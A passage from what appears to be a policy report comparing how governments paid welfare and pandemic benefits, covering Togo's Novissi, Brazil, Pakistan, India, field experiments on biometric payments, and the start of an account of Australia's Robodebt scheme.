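State unemployment systems have improved in places. By July 2023 the Labor Department had allocated about $1.4 billion in grants for work such as preventing fraud and recovering money, and officials in several states told GAO that they had used the help to buy identity-checking software and to pay people faster. But Congress took back hundreds of millions of dollars of this aid in the June 2023 deal to raise the federal debt ceiling (Route Fifty, *Pandemic unemployment insurance fraud could have cost $135B, says government watchdog*, 2023), and in 2025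 the Labor Department cancelled some of the remaining grants. When GAO published its fraud estimate, the department had yet to fully carry out 16 of the 26 recommendations GAO had made since 2018. The country still has 53 systems, so a law that promised displaced workers a set share of their old wages would start everywhere on time only if the slowest system could calculate that share.

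## Pandemic payments in low- and middle-income countries

Governments in poorer countries had far fewer tax and payroll records to work from when the pandemic began. Several still made their first payments about as soon as the United States did, using voter registers, identity databases and accounts that they or private firms had set up for other purposes.

### Comparisons across countries

*Cash Transfers in Pandemic Times* (Gentilini 2022), a World Bank study, uses a database of nearly 4,000 social protection measures in 223 economies. Cash transfers reached 1.36 billion people in 2020 and 2021, or one person in six worldwide. They reached about half the population of East Asia and of North America, but about a tenth of Africa's. Among low-income countries, only Gambia and Sudan reported paying more than a fifth of their people.

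Gentilini measured speed as the number of days between a programme's announcement and its first payment. The average across 98 programmes was 26 days. The fastest, a Colombian payment to people who tested positive for the virus, took two days, and the slowest, a voucher in Singapore, took 119. Governments that extended an existing programme took 18 days on average, compared with 31 for a new one. Speed also seemed to depend on how governments found recipients. Programmes that used a social registry, a register of households with details of their living conditions, took 11 days on average, compared with 25 for those that used other databases and 36 for those that enrolled people from scratch.

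These comparisons rest on very few programmes, since only four were extensions and only five used a social registry. The extensions took 16 to 25 days, while the 69 new programmes took 2 to 119, so some new programmes were faster than every extension. Gentilini describes social registries as more than three times as fast as the alternatives, but the averages support that only in comparison with enrolment from scratch.

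*Drivers of Timely and Large-Scale Cash Responses to COVID-19*, by Beazley, Marzi and Steller, examines how legislation, funding, the capacity to deliver services and other factors may have affected when 53 low- and middle-income countries made their first payments. The study came from SPACE, an advice service funded by the British, German and Australian governments. On average, governments first paid 107 days after their country's first reported COVID-19 case, according to Barca, who led SPACE. They tended to pay sooner if they used existing data and electronic payments.

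The 107 days can't be compared directly with Gentilini's 26, because the samples differ and the 107 days are counted from the first case instead of the announcement. Many governments announced no payments for weeks after their first case, so much of the longer wait was probably political.

Both studies measure only the time to the first payment, which may go to a small group. The SPACE study warns that many people, often including most of the poor, were paid later. A programme that never paid anyone has no first payment date, so the averages exclude the worst failures. Gentilini's 98 programmes are also less than a tenth of the 1,023 cash measures in the database.

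In Gentilini's comparison of 48 countries, the share of people who received cash correlated moderately (0.37) with the share already in a social registry. Registries covered only about a fifth of the population on average, and the pandemic also hit people well above the poverty line whom registries had never listed. Morocco, El Salvador, Bolivia and Mauritania all paid large shares of their populations despite having small registries. Countries with good registries also tend to have more money, more bank accounts and more experienced staff, so even a strong correlation would not show how much the registries themselves had helped. The histories of individual programmes are more informative on that question.

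### Togo's Novissi programme

Togo is a West African country of about 8 million people, and nine in ten of its workers are informal. In March 2020 it had no social registry, and its last census, from 2011, had not recorded household wealth. But it had a voter register with 3.6 million entries, updated in late 2019. Voters had stated where they lived and what work they did, so the government could use the register to find informal workers in locked-down areas.

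*Togo's Novissi Cash Transfer*, a case study for the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action (Debenedetti, 2021), reports that a small team built the enrolment and payment platform in 10 days. Applicants dialled a short code on any mobile phone, typed in their voter card number and surname, and added a second code that appeared only on the card. The second code mattered because voter numbers were still posted at some polling stations. If the register showed an eligible job and location, the government credited the applicant's mobile money account. Each month, women got about $22 and men about $20, in two instalments.

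The programme, called Novissi, opened on 8 April 2020. People made about 4 million attempts to register on the first day, and the platform crashed. The government and the phone companies upgraded their equipment, and within a week nearly 450,000 people had received money, about four-fifths of the 567,000 paid in the first two months. Even counting the 10 days spent building the programme, this was very fast for a country that started without a social registry.

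By March 2021, Togo had paid 819,972 people, about half of those who had registered. The payments were small, totaling $23.9 million, or about $29 per recipient. The World Economic Forum's *How Togo is charting its digital inclusion journey through innovative solutions* (2023) gives a later total of more than 920,000 recipients, around a quarter of the adult population.

Novissi's first rule favoured city residents who had lost work under lockdown, many of whom were not among the poorest Togolese. In late 2020 the government expanded the programme to poor rural areas with GiveDirectly, a charity that gives people cash. GiveDirectly supplied the money, and researchers helped choose the recipients. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe the method and test its accuracy in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*.

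The researchers first used wealth estimates based on satellite images to find the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, the country's smallest administrative areas. They then interviewed 8,915 phone users about their assets and living conditions, and matched the answers to records of each person's phone use, such as when and where they made calls and how much mobile money they moved. They trained a machine-learning model to identify the patterns of phone use associated with poverty, and used it to score every active subscriber. The budget covered 29% of the people who registered, so the government paid the registrants with the lowest scores.

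To test the method, Aiken and colleagues used survey data to simulate several ways of choosing the same number of recipients. The table shows each method's exclusion error, here the share of the poorest 29% it would have missed. The first column covers the actual rural programme, and the second covers a hypothetical national one.

| Way of choosing recipients | Missed in the 100 poorest cantons | Missed in a national programme |
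| --- | --- | --- |
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| People who spend least on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Farm workers first | 59% | 48% |
| Informal workers, Novissi's first rule | 78% | 76% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Formula based on a household survey | Not tested | 37% |

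The phone method did better than any other method available for the rural programme, but in the simulation it still missed 53% of the poorest 29%, the people it was meant to find. Each simulated programme pays exactly as many people as it aims to reach, so 53% of the phone method's recipients were also outside that group. Novissi's first rule would have done worse than a lottery at finding the poor, so even a register that is excellent for other purposes can be bad for this one.

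In the national simulation, a formula based on a household survey did much better, missing 37% of the poor. But Togo would have needed an up-to-date survey of every household to use it. A real formula would also do worse, because the simulated one was freshly calibrated on the same survey used to test it. The rural results are limited too, because the phone survey didn't measure consumption. The researchers had to define the "true" poor with another formula, which explained only about 48% of the variation in consumption.

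The phone scores also go out of date. When the model or the phone records were about 18 months old, the share of recipients who were among the poorest fell by 10% to 14%, which removed most of the advantage over choosing recipients by area. A government using the method every year would have to keep running new surveys.

The program also missed people before the algorithm chose anyone. Only about 40% of voters in the eligible areas tried to register, and 72% of those succeeded, after four attempts on average. If these losses are independent of one another and of the algorithm's errors, about 14% of the poorest voters in the area would receive the money (0.40 × 0.72 × 0.47). This estimate leaves out adults without a voter card. The real figure could be somewhat higher or lower because some people would have failed at more than one step.

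Phones were another obstacle. In the 2018–2019 survey, only 33% of rural women owned a phone, compared with 71% of rural men. People could register on a borrowed phone, but they needed their own SIM card.

A small trial in the summer of 2020 did much better. The government made all adults except civil servants eligible in Soudou, a canton under lockdown, and paid 85% of its adults. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one canton with about 5,700 recipients, and people under lockdown had a strong reason to apply. But everyone in Soudou could tell whether they qualified, whereas nobody in the later rural programme could predict a score calculated from phone records. People turned down because of such a score would also have little basis for an appeal, as with a secret poverty formula.

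Aiken and colleagues worked with a budget of $4 million, which would have paid each of the 154,238 registered people only about $26. In their model, every targeting method did more good than an equal split, if the government chose the number of recipients well. Hanna and Olken reached a similar conclusion for Indonesia and Peru, also because the budget was small and fixed.

### Brazil's app

Brazil was much better prepared. Its register of low-income households, the Cadastro Único, covered more than 70 million people, and a state bank, Caixa, already paid the main cash benefit, Bolsa Família, to about 14 million families. But tens of millions of street vendors, drivers and cleaners earned too much to be on the register and had no formal employer to report their wages.

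President Bolsonaro signed the law creating Auxílio Emergencial (emergency aid) on 2 April 2020. It paid 600 reais a month, then about $115, and twice as much to single mothers. The government automatically enrolled Bolsa Família recipients and other people in the Cadastro Único who qualified. Everyone else could apply on an app or website from 7 April by giving a tax number and declaring their family's income. A state data company then checked federal records for formal wages, pensions or other benefits.

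Caixa made the first payments on 9 April, seven days after the law. By early May it had paid about 50 million people, roughly three-quarters of the 68 million who eventually received the money. More than half of the 68 million had enrolled through the app or website. Gentilini reports that Caixa opened 14 million new accounts by smartphone, which means many people got an account and the benefit at the same time.

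The app still depended on older records. Applicants needed a valid tax number, and people whose number had lapsed queued outside tax offices during the epidemic. Others queued at Caixa branches because they could not use the app or wanted cash. The government could check formal earnings but had to take people's word for informal ones, a weakness shared by American unemployment insurance for the self-employed. Brazil's federal audit court estimated in 2021 that about 54 billion reais, or 18% of the programme's 2020 spending, had gone to people who weren't entitled to it.

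The benefit replaced a useful amount of income. Gentilini cites a study of ten Latin American countries in which Busso and colleagues found that social assistance replaced only a small share of potential lost earnings in all but Brazil and Bolivia.

Brazil's payments fell to 300 reais in September 2020 and stopped in December. They began again in April 2021, in smaller amounts, and ended that October. Only people who had already qualified could receive the 2021 payments, so those who fell into poverty after the list closed were excluded. Brazil still had the register and the accounts in January 2021, so the three-month gap was a political and budgetary decision.

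### Pakistan's text messages

Pakistan's government announced an emergency payment, Ehsaas Emergency Cash, on 24 March 2020 and began paying it on 9 April, 16 days later. Each eligible family received a single payment of 12,000 rupees, or about $75. The first payments went to women who already received a regular benefit called Kafaalat.

To find other families, the government asked people to text their national identity card number to 8171. Officials checked each number against the national identity database and a social registry. The registry came from a door-to-door survey of about 27 million households in 2010 and 2011, and the replacement survey was unfinished. Because the data was old, officials also looked for recent signs of wealth, using crude checks that required no home visits. They turned down people who had travelled abroad, owned a car, worked for the government or ran up large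 phone bills.

Officials can use signs of wealth to rule out people on a list, but not to find people who never asked for help. The text messages partly solved that problem by bringing in families the old survey had missed or scored as too well off. Gentilini describes Pakistan's data as large in scale but in need of this kind of supplement.

Families collected the money in cash from agents of two banks after a fingerprint check. By mid-May, five weeks after payments started, about 8 million families had received it. The total eventually reached almost 15 million families, around half the country's population. Payment was much slower than enrolment by text message, partly because millions of people had to go to a pay point in person and the government had to keep people apart. People without a valid identity card could not get the money, and some elderly people and manual labourers had to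 wait because the machines could not read their worn fingerprints.

### India's existing accounts

India's government chose the quickest method, paying people through bank accounts they already had. In 2014 it had begun the Jan Dhan programme to give every household a basic bank account, and by 2020 women held more than 200 million of these accounts. On 26 March 2020, two days after announcing a national lockdown, the government promised each of these women 500 rupees a month for three months, about $20 in all. Banks began crediting the first instalment eight days later, on 3 April, and asked women to collect it on different days depending on the last digit of their account number.

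Every account holder was entitled to the payment, with no application, new list or income check, so the programme covered nearly everyone entitled within weeks. But its rule left out a large share of the poor and included many people who were not poor. In April 2020 Pande, Schaner, Troyer Moore and Stacy, researchers working with Yale University, used a 2018 survey to estimate that more than half of India's poor women, about 176 million, had no Jan Dhan account. Some of those women may have lived with someone who did, so the share of poor households that received nothing may have been smaller.

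The government had another register that matched need better, the list of about 800 million people entitled to subsidised food, and used it to hand out extra grain. It could have given the people on that list cash as well, but it would first have had to match them to bank accounts, which takes time.

People also need a way to withdraw or spend the money in their accounts. Gentilini describes a survey by Gelb and colleagues in which women who could not read and whose household had no smartphone had a 1% to 3.9% probability of reporting that they used digital payments. During a lockdown, most of them would have needed a bank branch or a local agent to get the money. Later experiments have tested how well India's biometric payments reach people in ordinary times.

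### Payments that came late

In the spring of 2020, Peru's government decided to extend help to most households through a payment called Bono Familiar Universal. Households already in its social registry began to receive the money in May, while those that had to register first waited until August, even though the same law and budget covered both groups. Delivering the money was also a problem, because fewer than half of Peruvian adults had a bank account before the pandemic.

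The Philippines passed a law in late March 2020 to pay about 18 million households. Cho and Johnson, whom Gentilini cites, found that most households received food within two weeks of the first lockdown, but the cash took between a few weeks and several months. The national household register was years old, and local officials had to fill in forms, check families and, in many places, hand out the money in person. The government waived identity requirements for people without documents, which helped them open accounts but could not correct the register. Between March and December 2020, the share of the poorest fifth of households receiving government help fell by almost 7 percentage points, while the share receiving help from charities and churches rose.

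Uganda struggled to pay even its existing recipients. Barca reports that officials suspended these payments between March and June 2020, and that they took almost three months to write procedures for paying people safely. Uganda had a list of recipients and a widely used mobile money system, but no plan for running the programme when staff and recipients could no longer meet. Writing that plan took longer than building Novissi from nothing.

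Where the technology was new, governments could also enrol people faster than they paid them. In Namibia, about 739,000 people were eligible for a one-off grant that they could request by text message. The volume of messages overwhelmed the system, which had to be redesigned, but 579,000 people had still applied within a week. By then, only about 20% of the target population had been paid.

### Whether poor countries can leap ahead

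Enthusiasts for digital payments argue that poor countries can skip the decades that rich ones spent building tax offices and payrolls, just as many of them adopted mobile phones without first laying landlines. Good evidence supports part of that claim. Togo had no programme in place, yet made 450,000 payments in under three weeks. Jordan confirmed daily workers' identities by text message and paid them through electronic wallets. Within two weeks, it had paid about 188,000 of the 200,000 people chosen. Worldwide, 763 million people received pandemic payments only through digital channels, compared with 175 million who were paid only by hand.

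The new tools worked quickly because they could draw on older and slower ones.

| | In place before 2020 | Added in 2020 | Main groups left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Togo | Voter register, mobile money | Enrolment by phone, later phone-based poverty scores | Rural poor at first, people without a voter card or SIM card |
| Brazil | Register of poor households, tax numbers, state bank | Enrolment app, new digital accounts | People without a valid tax number or internet access |
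| Pakistan | National identity database, old household survey, bank agents | Requests by text message, checks for signs of wealth | People without a valid identity card |
| India | Women's basic bank accounts | Very little | Poor women without an account |

These countries made payments without a record of what everybody earned, but they relied on records of who everybody was, and each had spent years registering its people before the pandemic. Kinshasa, the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, came closest to an exception. The authorities there built a register during the crisis from anonymised data held by mobile phone companies. But they were still relying on existing customer lists, which left out people without phones.

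Most of the programmes were also short. Transfers lasted 4.5 months on average, and governments extended only 16% of the measures for which data exist. Novissi paid informal workers in the capital for three months, India also paid for three, and Pakistan paid families a single sum. A rushed system can run for a few months with a closed list of recipients and little provision for correcting mistakes. If it had to replace wages for years, officials would need to add people who lost their jobs, remove those who had died and investigate complaints every month.

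In 2020 South Africa created an emergency grant of 350 rand a month for unemployed adults, who applied online or by phone. Millions of people were still receiving it in 2025. In January 2025 a high court ruled that the government could not accept applications only online, because this excluded eligible people. The court also found fault with the automated checks. The government sought to appeal.

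The four countries still use much of their pandemic payment systems, even where the emergency benefits have ended. Brazil relaunched Bolsa Família in 2023, and Caixa pays it through the app it introduced during the pandemic. Pakistan still uses the number 8171 for its main cash benefit, and used the same programme to pay emergency grants to more than 2.7 million families after the 2022 floods. India had more than 550 million Jan Dhan accounts by 2025, and several states now pay women a monthly sum directly into their bank accounts.

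Togo kept mobile money but has moved away from the phone scores it used to choose recipients during the pandemic. When it began a new national transfer in December 2025, it paid households through the two phone companies, but officials selected them from census data and confirmed the choices with visits to more than 1,700 villages, according to Togo First's *After Lomé Launch, Togo Expands Cash Transfers Nationwide* (2025). Phone scores were useful when staff could not travel and better data did not exist, but with more time the government returned to the older method.

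Togo has also been replacing the borrowed voter register. In the presentation *A gateway to social and economic inclusion and public sector modernization*, Devo, the head of Togo's identification agency, calls the pandemic a key accelerator of the national identity project. Parliament passed the biometric identification law in 2020. allAfrica's *Togo* (2026) reported that more than 6 million people had registered by September 2026, with one region, Kara, still to be covered. Togo's slides for ID4Africa, a forum on identity systems, date the first integration of its social registry to 2025. A register of the whole population has taken more than six years, compared with 10 days to build the platform.

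Lack of money has limited payments at least as much as the difficulty of delivering them. By Gentilini's count, high-income countries spent about 93 times as much per person on their pandemic response as low-income countries. In November 2026 allAfrica reported that the budget of ASTRE, Togo's programme for its poorest households, would rise almost ninefold in 2027, to 31.56 billion CFA francs (about €48 million). Shared equally among all Togolese, that would be about €6 each for the year.

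## Field experiments on how benefits are paid

Field experiments can separate the effect of a payment system from other differences between places, which comparisons between countries in the pandemic can't do. Researchers choose at random which areas switch to a new system first, while the benefit itself stays roughly the same.

In the largest of these experiments, in India and Indonesia, governments ran the new systems themselves for millions of people and faced the delays and local resistance that a small charity pilot would avoid.

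### Paying people sooner

India's public works programme entitles every rural household to 100 days of paid manual work a year. It is hard to run because who must be paid, and how much, can change every week. In the state of Andhra Pradesh, clerks typed up attendance sheets and the state sent wages through district and subdistrict offices to post office accounts. In 2012, workers on this system waited an average of 34 days to be paid after finishing a spell of work, although the legal limit was 14. They spent nearly two hours collecting each payment.

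The state's new system used smartcards and moved the payments to banks. The state also used the cards to pay pensions to old people, widows and disabled people. The banks' contractors hired a woman in each village to hand out the cash. A worker put the card into a portable reader, which picked one of ten fingers at random to scan, compared the scan with the print stored on the card and printed a receipt. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) studied 157 subdistricts with about 19 million people. A lottery chose 112 of them to switch first, and the other 45 waited more than two years.

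In the subdistricts that went first, workers got their wages 6 to 10 days sooner and spent 22 fewer minutes collecting each payment. They still waited 24 to 28 days, well over the legal limit. These averages include villages in those subdistricts that had not yet switched. In villages that had switched, collection took about 33 minutes less, and people without a card saved as much time as people with one. That suggests the time saving came mostly from having someone in the village to pay people, rather than from the fingerprint reader. The shorter wait for wages is harder to explain, because the wait fell by a similar amount in villages that had not switched, though that estimate is imprecise. Neither comparison between villages was randomised.

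The state of Bihar tried to speed up the same works programme by removing approvals. Village councils there received money in advance and asked for more when it ran out. Two higher tiers of officials had to approve each request, and refilling an account took three months on average. *E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2022) describes an alternative that the researchers worked on with the state. From September 2012, councils in 69 randomly chosen blocks (subdistricts) could enter workers' names and the wages they were owed, and a computer system then released the money automatically. The experiment covered 195 blocks with a population of 33 million.

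Workers waited longer for their wages under the new system. In the first months, people in the comparison blocks reported waiting about 70 days, and people in the new system reported waiting 46 days more. From January to March 2013, the gap was 37 days. These figures are rough because the survey found few people who had worked, but official records also show delays 38% longer under the new system.

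Banerjee and colleagues trace the delay to two causes. Most councils lacked the equipment or skills to enter the data themselves, so officials had to travel to the block office, and they often put off the trip. The bank, which used to get one consolidated invoice from a council, now got many small ones and let them pile up before processing them. The reform had removed two approvals, but it gave data entry to the councils, the level of government least equipped to do it. Councils also had to finish the paperwork before paying people, whereas under the old system they could pay from their advance and do the paperwork months later.

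### Stopping money from going missing

Leakage is the share of a programme's spending that never reaches the intended people. In Andhra Pradesh, officials commonly recorded work in the name of a real villager who had done none, then kept the wages. A fingerprint check makes this harder, because the villager has to be present and gets a receipt.

In the subdistricts that switched first, households earned 24% more from the works programme, while the government spent no more than elsewhere. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that leakage from the programme fell from about 31% of spending to 18%. That estimate is less certain than the rise in earnings. Many households held more than one job card, and correcting for the extra cards added enough noise that a fall this large would turn up by chance about one time in nine. Leakage from pensions fell from about 6% to 3%. Only people with the biometric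 cards gained, so the fingerprints seem to have mattered here.

The share of households that got work rose by 7 percentage points, from 42%, despite a worry beforehand that officials who could steal less would stop organising work. Local budgets were capped, so officials could not invent more workers elsewhere, and many seem to have turned fictitious jobs into real ones. In the study area, the new payment system for the works programme cost about $4 million a year and reduced leakage by an estimated $38.5 million a year.

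Bihar's reform also reduced theft, even though it slowed payments. Councils in the new system spent 24% less than the others over the seven months of the experiment. For part of that period, the central government had frozen Bihar's funds, and local officials went on strike for two weeks. When the programme was running normally, from January to March, the gap was 31%. Households in the new system reported no less work than elsewhere, and surveyors found as many of the programme's projects.

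To check whether the missing spending had been theft, Banerjee and colleagues matched six million names on the payment records against a census. Under the new system, 5% fewer workers were missing from the census. Officials in the new system also declared about 10% less wealth in their mandatory sworn statements than their colleagues did. Self-declared wealth is weak evidence on its own, but this gap is hard to explain if the officials had been honest all along.

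The government kept the savings, and workers didn't benefit but had to wait longer to be paid. Districts across India adopted a similar system between 2012 and 2015, and spending on wages fell by 19% in the year of adoption. Spending stayed lower for several years, so officials don't seem to have quickly found a way around the new controls.

In Indonesia the government delivered rice for poor households to villages. Much of the loss occurred because local leaders often divided the rice among many more people than were on the official list. In 2018 the government began replacing the rice with electronic vouchers of about the same value, which recipients could spend on rice and eggs at private shops. *Financial Spillover Effects from Electronic Government Transfers* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) reports that banks had to aim for at least two agents in every village of the randomly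 selected districts.

Using data from all 105 districts in the experiment, the same team had reported in 2023 that households on the list received 46% more assistance with vouchers than with rice. Among the poorest 15% of households, the poverty rate fell by a fifth, a very large effect for a change that added almost nothing to the benefit. Like the identification cards in the earlier Indonesian experiment, the vouchers weakened village heads' control over who got what. Households off the list presumably lost the rice they used to share, and some of them will have been poor, since Indonesia's poverty formula misses many poor people.

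The 2025 paper detected no wider financial effects from the new banking agents, but the agents handled payments from other government programmes as well as the vouchers. A payment channel that a state builds for one benefit can therefore carry another, which would be useful in an emergency, even if it does little to change how people otherwise use banks.

### Strict checks and the people they exclude

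Andhra Pradesh let people collect benefits without a fingerprint check. The state moved a village to the new system once 40% of its recipients had enrolled, and the village agent paid everyone else by hand from a list. These manual payments left a way to steal. About 11% of the households the researchers looked for in the works programme did not exist, and the smartcards made no clear difference to that share. Muralidharan and colleagues at first regarded the manual payments as a loophole, but came to think they had probably protected people who could not get a card or whose fingerprints the reader rejected.

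The state of Jharkhand introduced a stricter system in 2016, when it began putting fingerprint readers in the shops that sell subsidised grain. A household could normally buy its ration only if the reader matched a member's fingerprint to an Aadhaar (India's biometric ID) number linked to the household's ration card. The three researchers again arranged for the state to introduce the readers in a random order, this time among areas with about 15 million beneficiaries.

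In a 2020 version of their paper, they reported that the fingerprint requirement did not reduce leakage. The requirement made collecting rations slightly more costly for the average household, and households that had not linked an Aadhaar number received 10% less than they would have otherwise.

In 2017 the state began to use the readers' records to decide how much grain to send to each shop. If the records implied that a dealer should still have grain left over from earlier months, the state subtracted it from the next delivery. Leakage then fell a lot. But dealers who had sold that grain illegally no longer had it, and many passed the shortage on to their customers. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) estimates that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their benefits at some point during the reforms.

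The state was also removing households from the register. In March 2017 its chief secretary said it would cancel every ration card not linked to an Aadhaar number, according to The Wire, an Indian news site. The government repeated the requirement in February 2019, after the Supreme Court had allowed it for welfare benefits. When the researchers traced a sample of cancelled cards in ten districts, about nine in ten had belonged to real households, not the fictitious ones that such checks are supposed to remove. Some of the real households may no longer have qualified.

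The same researchers therefore found that biometric checks helped recipients in one Indian state and hurt many of them in another.

| | Andhra Pradesh | Jharkhand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit | Wages and pensions in cash | Subsidised grain |
| Who handed it over | A new agent living in the village | The same dealers as before |
| Common form of theft | Claims in the names of people who got nothing | Dealers giving real customers less than their due |
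| People without a card or linked number | Paid by hand from a list | At risk of getting nothing |
| Leakage after the check began | Fell | No change until the state cut deliveries to dealers |

Part of the difference lies in the kind of theft. Jharkhand's main problem was dealers who gave customers less than their full ration. Fingerprint readers were a poor remedy because they confirm who came to the shop, not how much grain the dealer weighed out. They helped catch dealers only once the state compared sales with stocks, and the way it did so left customers with less grain to make up for stock that had disappeared months earlier. The state could have written off the old shortages and started counting from zero.

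The manual payments in Andhra Pradesh probably explain much of the rest, since nobody there had to lose money because of a missing card or a faulty reader. This explanation isn't certain, because the two programmes differed in several ways and nobody randomised the manual option. Manual payment may also be hard to copy online. An agent who lives in a village can often recognise a neighbour without a card, but the American states that let applicants vouch for themselves on a website in 2020 had nobody who could recognise them.

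### Getting people to claim

Payment reforms mostly help people who are already enrolled. American researchers have studied how to reach people who aren't, starting with the cheapest method, writing to them.

Linos, Prohofsky and colleagues (2022), in *Can Nudges Increase Take-Up of the EITC?*, ran six experiments with a total of one million observations. They sent messages to households that might be missing the earned income tax credit, varying the wording, design, sender and delivery method. None of the messages had a detectable effect on whether people filed a tax return or claimed the credit. California Policy Lab's *Increasing Take-Up of the Earned Income Tax Credit* (2020), a report on the same project, describes a two-year effort to reach low-income Californians, who could claim a state credit on top of the federal one.

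Information raised take-up in the older study, where people had already filed a return and had little left to do. Many of the Californians would have had to prepare a return from scratch. A letter makes it easier to learn about a benefit, but it doesn't reduce the paperwork needed to claim it.

Some people may also never have read the messages, and others may not have qualified. The experiments didn't include a group that the tax office enrolled automatically, so they can't show how much better automatic enrolment would have worked. But their million observations suggest that a government won't reach non-filers with reminders alone. Automatic enrolment, which the Treasury used for Social Security recipients in 2020, doesn't require people to reply.

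In-person help makes more difference than letters, judging by what happens when the government takes it away. Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, studied the closings of local Social Security Administration offices, where staff help people apply for disability benefits. This was not an experiment, but they present evidence that the timing of the closings was effectively random, so areas that lost an office later can serve as a comparison group for areas that lost one earlier.

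Applications in the surrounding areas fell by 10% and the number of people who ended up with benefits fell by 16%. The second figure is larger because the closings discouraged many people who would have qualified. Deshpande and Li report a loss of 3.3 applications and 2.6 approvals per zip code each quarter. Given the percentage declines, there were about 33 applications and 16 approvals before a closing, so roughly half of applicants succeeded. If all the lost approvals belonged to people whom the closings kept from applying, about 79% of those people would have succeeded (2.6 / 3.3).

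The application procedure deterred people who needed the benefit, although economists have sometimes defended awkward procedures on the grounds that they deter people who don't. The effect was largest for people with little education and for those with moderately severe conditions, who may have had a good case but needed help to make it.

Crowding mattered more than the extra distance to the next office. When an office closed, its applicants went to neighbouring ones, which became busier for everybody. The finding is useful to any government that expects a rush of claims, since people living near an office that stays open can also lose out.

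### How long the changes took

The experiments also show how quickly a government can replace a payment system when it is trying to.

| System | Progress |
| --- | --- |
| Smartcards, Andhra Pradesh | About 50% of payments after two years |
| Automatic wage requests, Bihar | 60% of councils had used it at least once after seven months |
| The national system that followed, in Bihar | All blocks after just over two years |
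| Electronic payment of a cash transfer, Philippines | About 40% after five years |
| Electronic payment of Social Security, United States | More than 15 years to finish |

The figures for Andhra Pradesh, the Philippines and the United States come from Muralidharan and colleagues, who consider the Indian pace fast by comparison. It was, but the two years leave out a lot of earlier work on the smartcard project, which Andhra Pradesh had started in 2006. In eight districts the banks had achieved very little by the end of 2009, and the state restarted the project there with banks that had already learned how to do it elsewhere. The experiment took place in those eight districts, so it began after the state had solved the worst problems. Even then, the share of payments made with cards ranged from 31% to nearly 100% across districts.

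This seems very slow next to Togo's 10 days, but Togo could pay people through existing mobile money accounts. In Andhra Pradesh the state and its banks had to take millions of people's fingerprints, hire and train someone in each village, and get cash to them reliably.

People who lose from a reform can also get it reversed. In Bihar, officials lobbied hard against the new system, and the state dropped it after seven months. Banerjee and colleagues believe the lobbying worked because the only figures available at the time showed lower spending and slower payments, which made the programme look as if it was failing. The household survey later showed that people were getting as much work as before, and it helped India's rural development ministry make the case for the national system in 2015.

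Andhra Pradesh nearly abandoned its smartcards in 2013 for a similar reason. Political leaders kept hearing complaints from local officials, some of whom were losing money, but heard much less from recipients. When the researchers surveyed people who had used or enrolled for the cards, 90% of workers and 93% of pensioners preferred them to the old system. A government building a payment system during a crisis would probably not have such a survey in time.

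None of these experiments tested a sudden nationwide surge in recipients. In the Asian programmes, most recipients were already on a list, and the state moved them to the new system in stages, so officials could concentrate staff and equipment on the areas that went first. If millions of people across a country lost their jobs within a year, the government would have to enrol them as well as pay them, and the last areas could not wait two years for the new system.

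A surge would probably cause worse crowding than these studies measured. The American offices became congested after nearby offices closed, without an unusual rise in the number of people seeking help. In Bihar, the bank fell behind when only about a third of the blocks in the experiment changed how they submitted invoices, at a time when few households were working on the programme.

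## Inquiries into failed welfare computer systems

Judges, auditors and parliamentary committees study systems that have already harmed people, whereas field experiments follow reforms that officials hoped would work. These investigators can often demand internal documents and question the officials involved. Because they look only at failures, their findings can't be used to estimate how often such systems fail. The four cases here are notorious cases from rich countries, and in three of them the worst damage came from demands that people repay money.

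### Robodebt in Australia

Australian benefits for people without work depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Claimants reported their own earnings to the Department of Human Services, while employers told the tax office what they had paid each worker over the year. The department had long compared the two records. If they differed a lot, an official read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year.

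In 2015 the Australian government decided to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, which would have taken 43 years at the old pace. The new scheme, later known as Robodebt, got through them by leaving out most of the investigation. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), heard 115 witnesses. Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), describes how the scheme worked.

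The system took the employer's total and prompted the person to explain the difference online. If the person didn't reply, or only confirmed the total, the system divided it evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, often the whole year. Wherever this averaged income was high enough to reduce the benefit, the system recorded an overpayment.

A hypothetical worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, A$26,000 in total, and then loses the job. For the other 13 fortnights, the worker claims a benefit and correctly reports no income. Under a simplified version of the real rules, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

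- Benefit received: 13 × A$500 = A$6,500, all of it correct.
- Averaged income: A$26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 in every fortnight.
- Benefit due at that income: A$500 − 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$50.
- False overpayment: 13 × (A$500 − A$50) = A$5,850.
- Demand with a 10% penalty: A$6,435.

The worker would have to repay almost the whole benefit, even though both records were accurate. The error came from using a yearly total to estimate income in particular fortnights. Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but people who claim benefits for part of a year usually do so because their earnings have changed. The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that students were especially at risk because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

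The letters asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Officials left out the compliance team's phone number so that people would have to respond online. Letters went to old addresses and to online accounts that former claimants no longer checked. If someone didn't answer, the department could deduct money from current benefits, take a tax refund or call in debt collectors.

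A 2015 pilot of Australia's Robodebt scheme showed that only about 40% of people made contact. According to the Royal Commission passages in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, this meant about 60% of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably wrong. Nobody properly evaluated the pilot before September 2016, when the department went from a trial of about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those put through the online system, had debts based on income averaging.

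### Why Robodebt lasted four years

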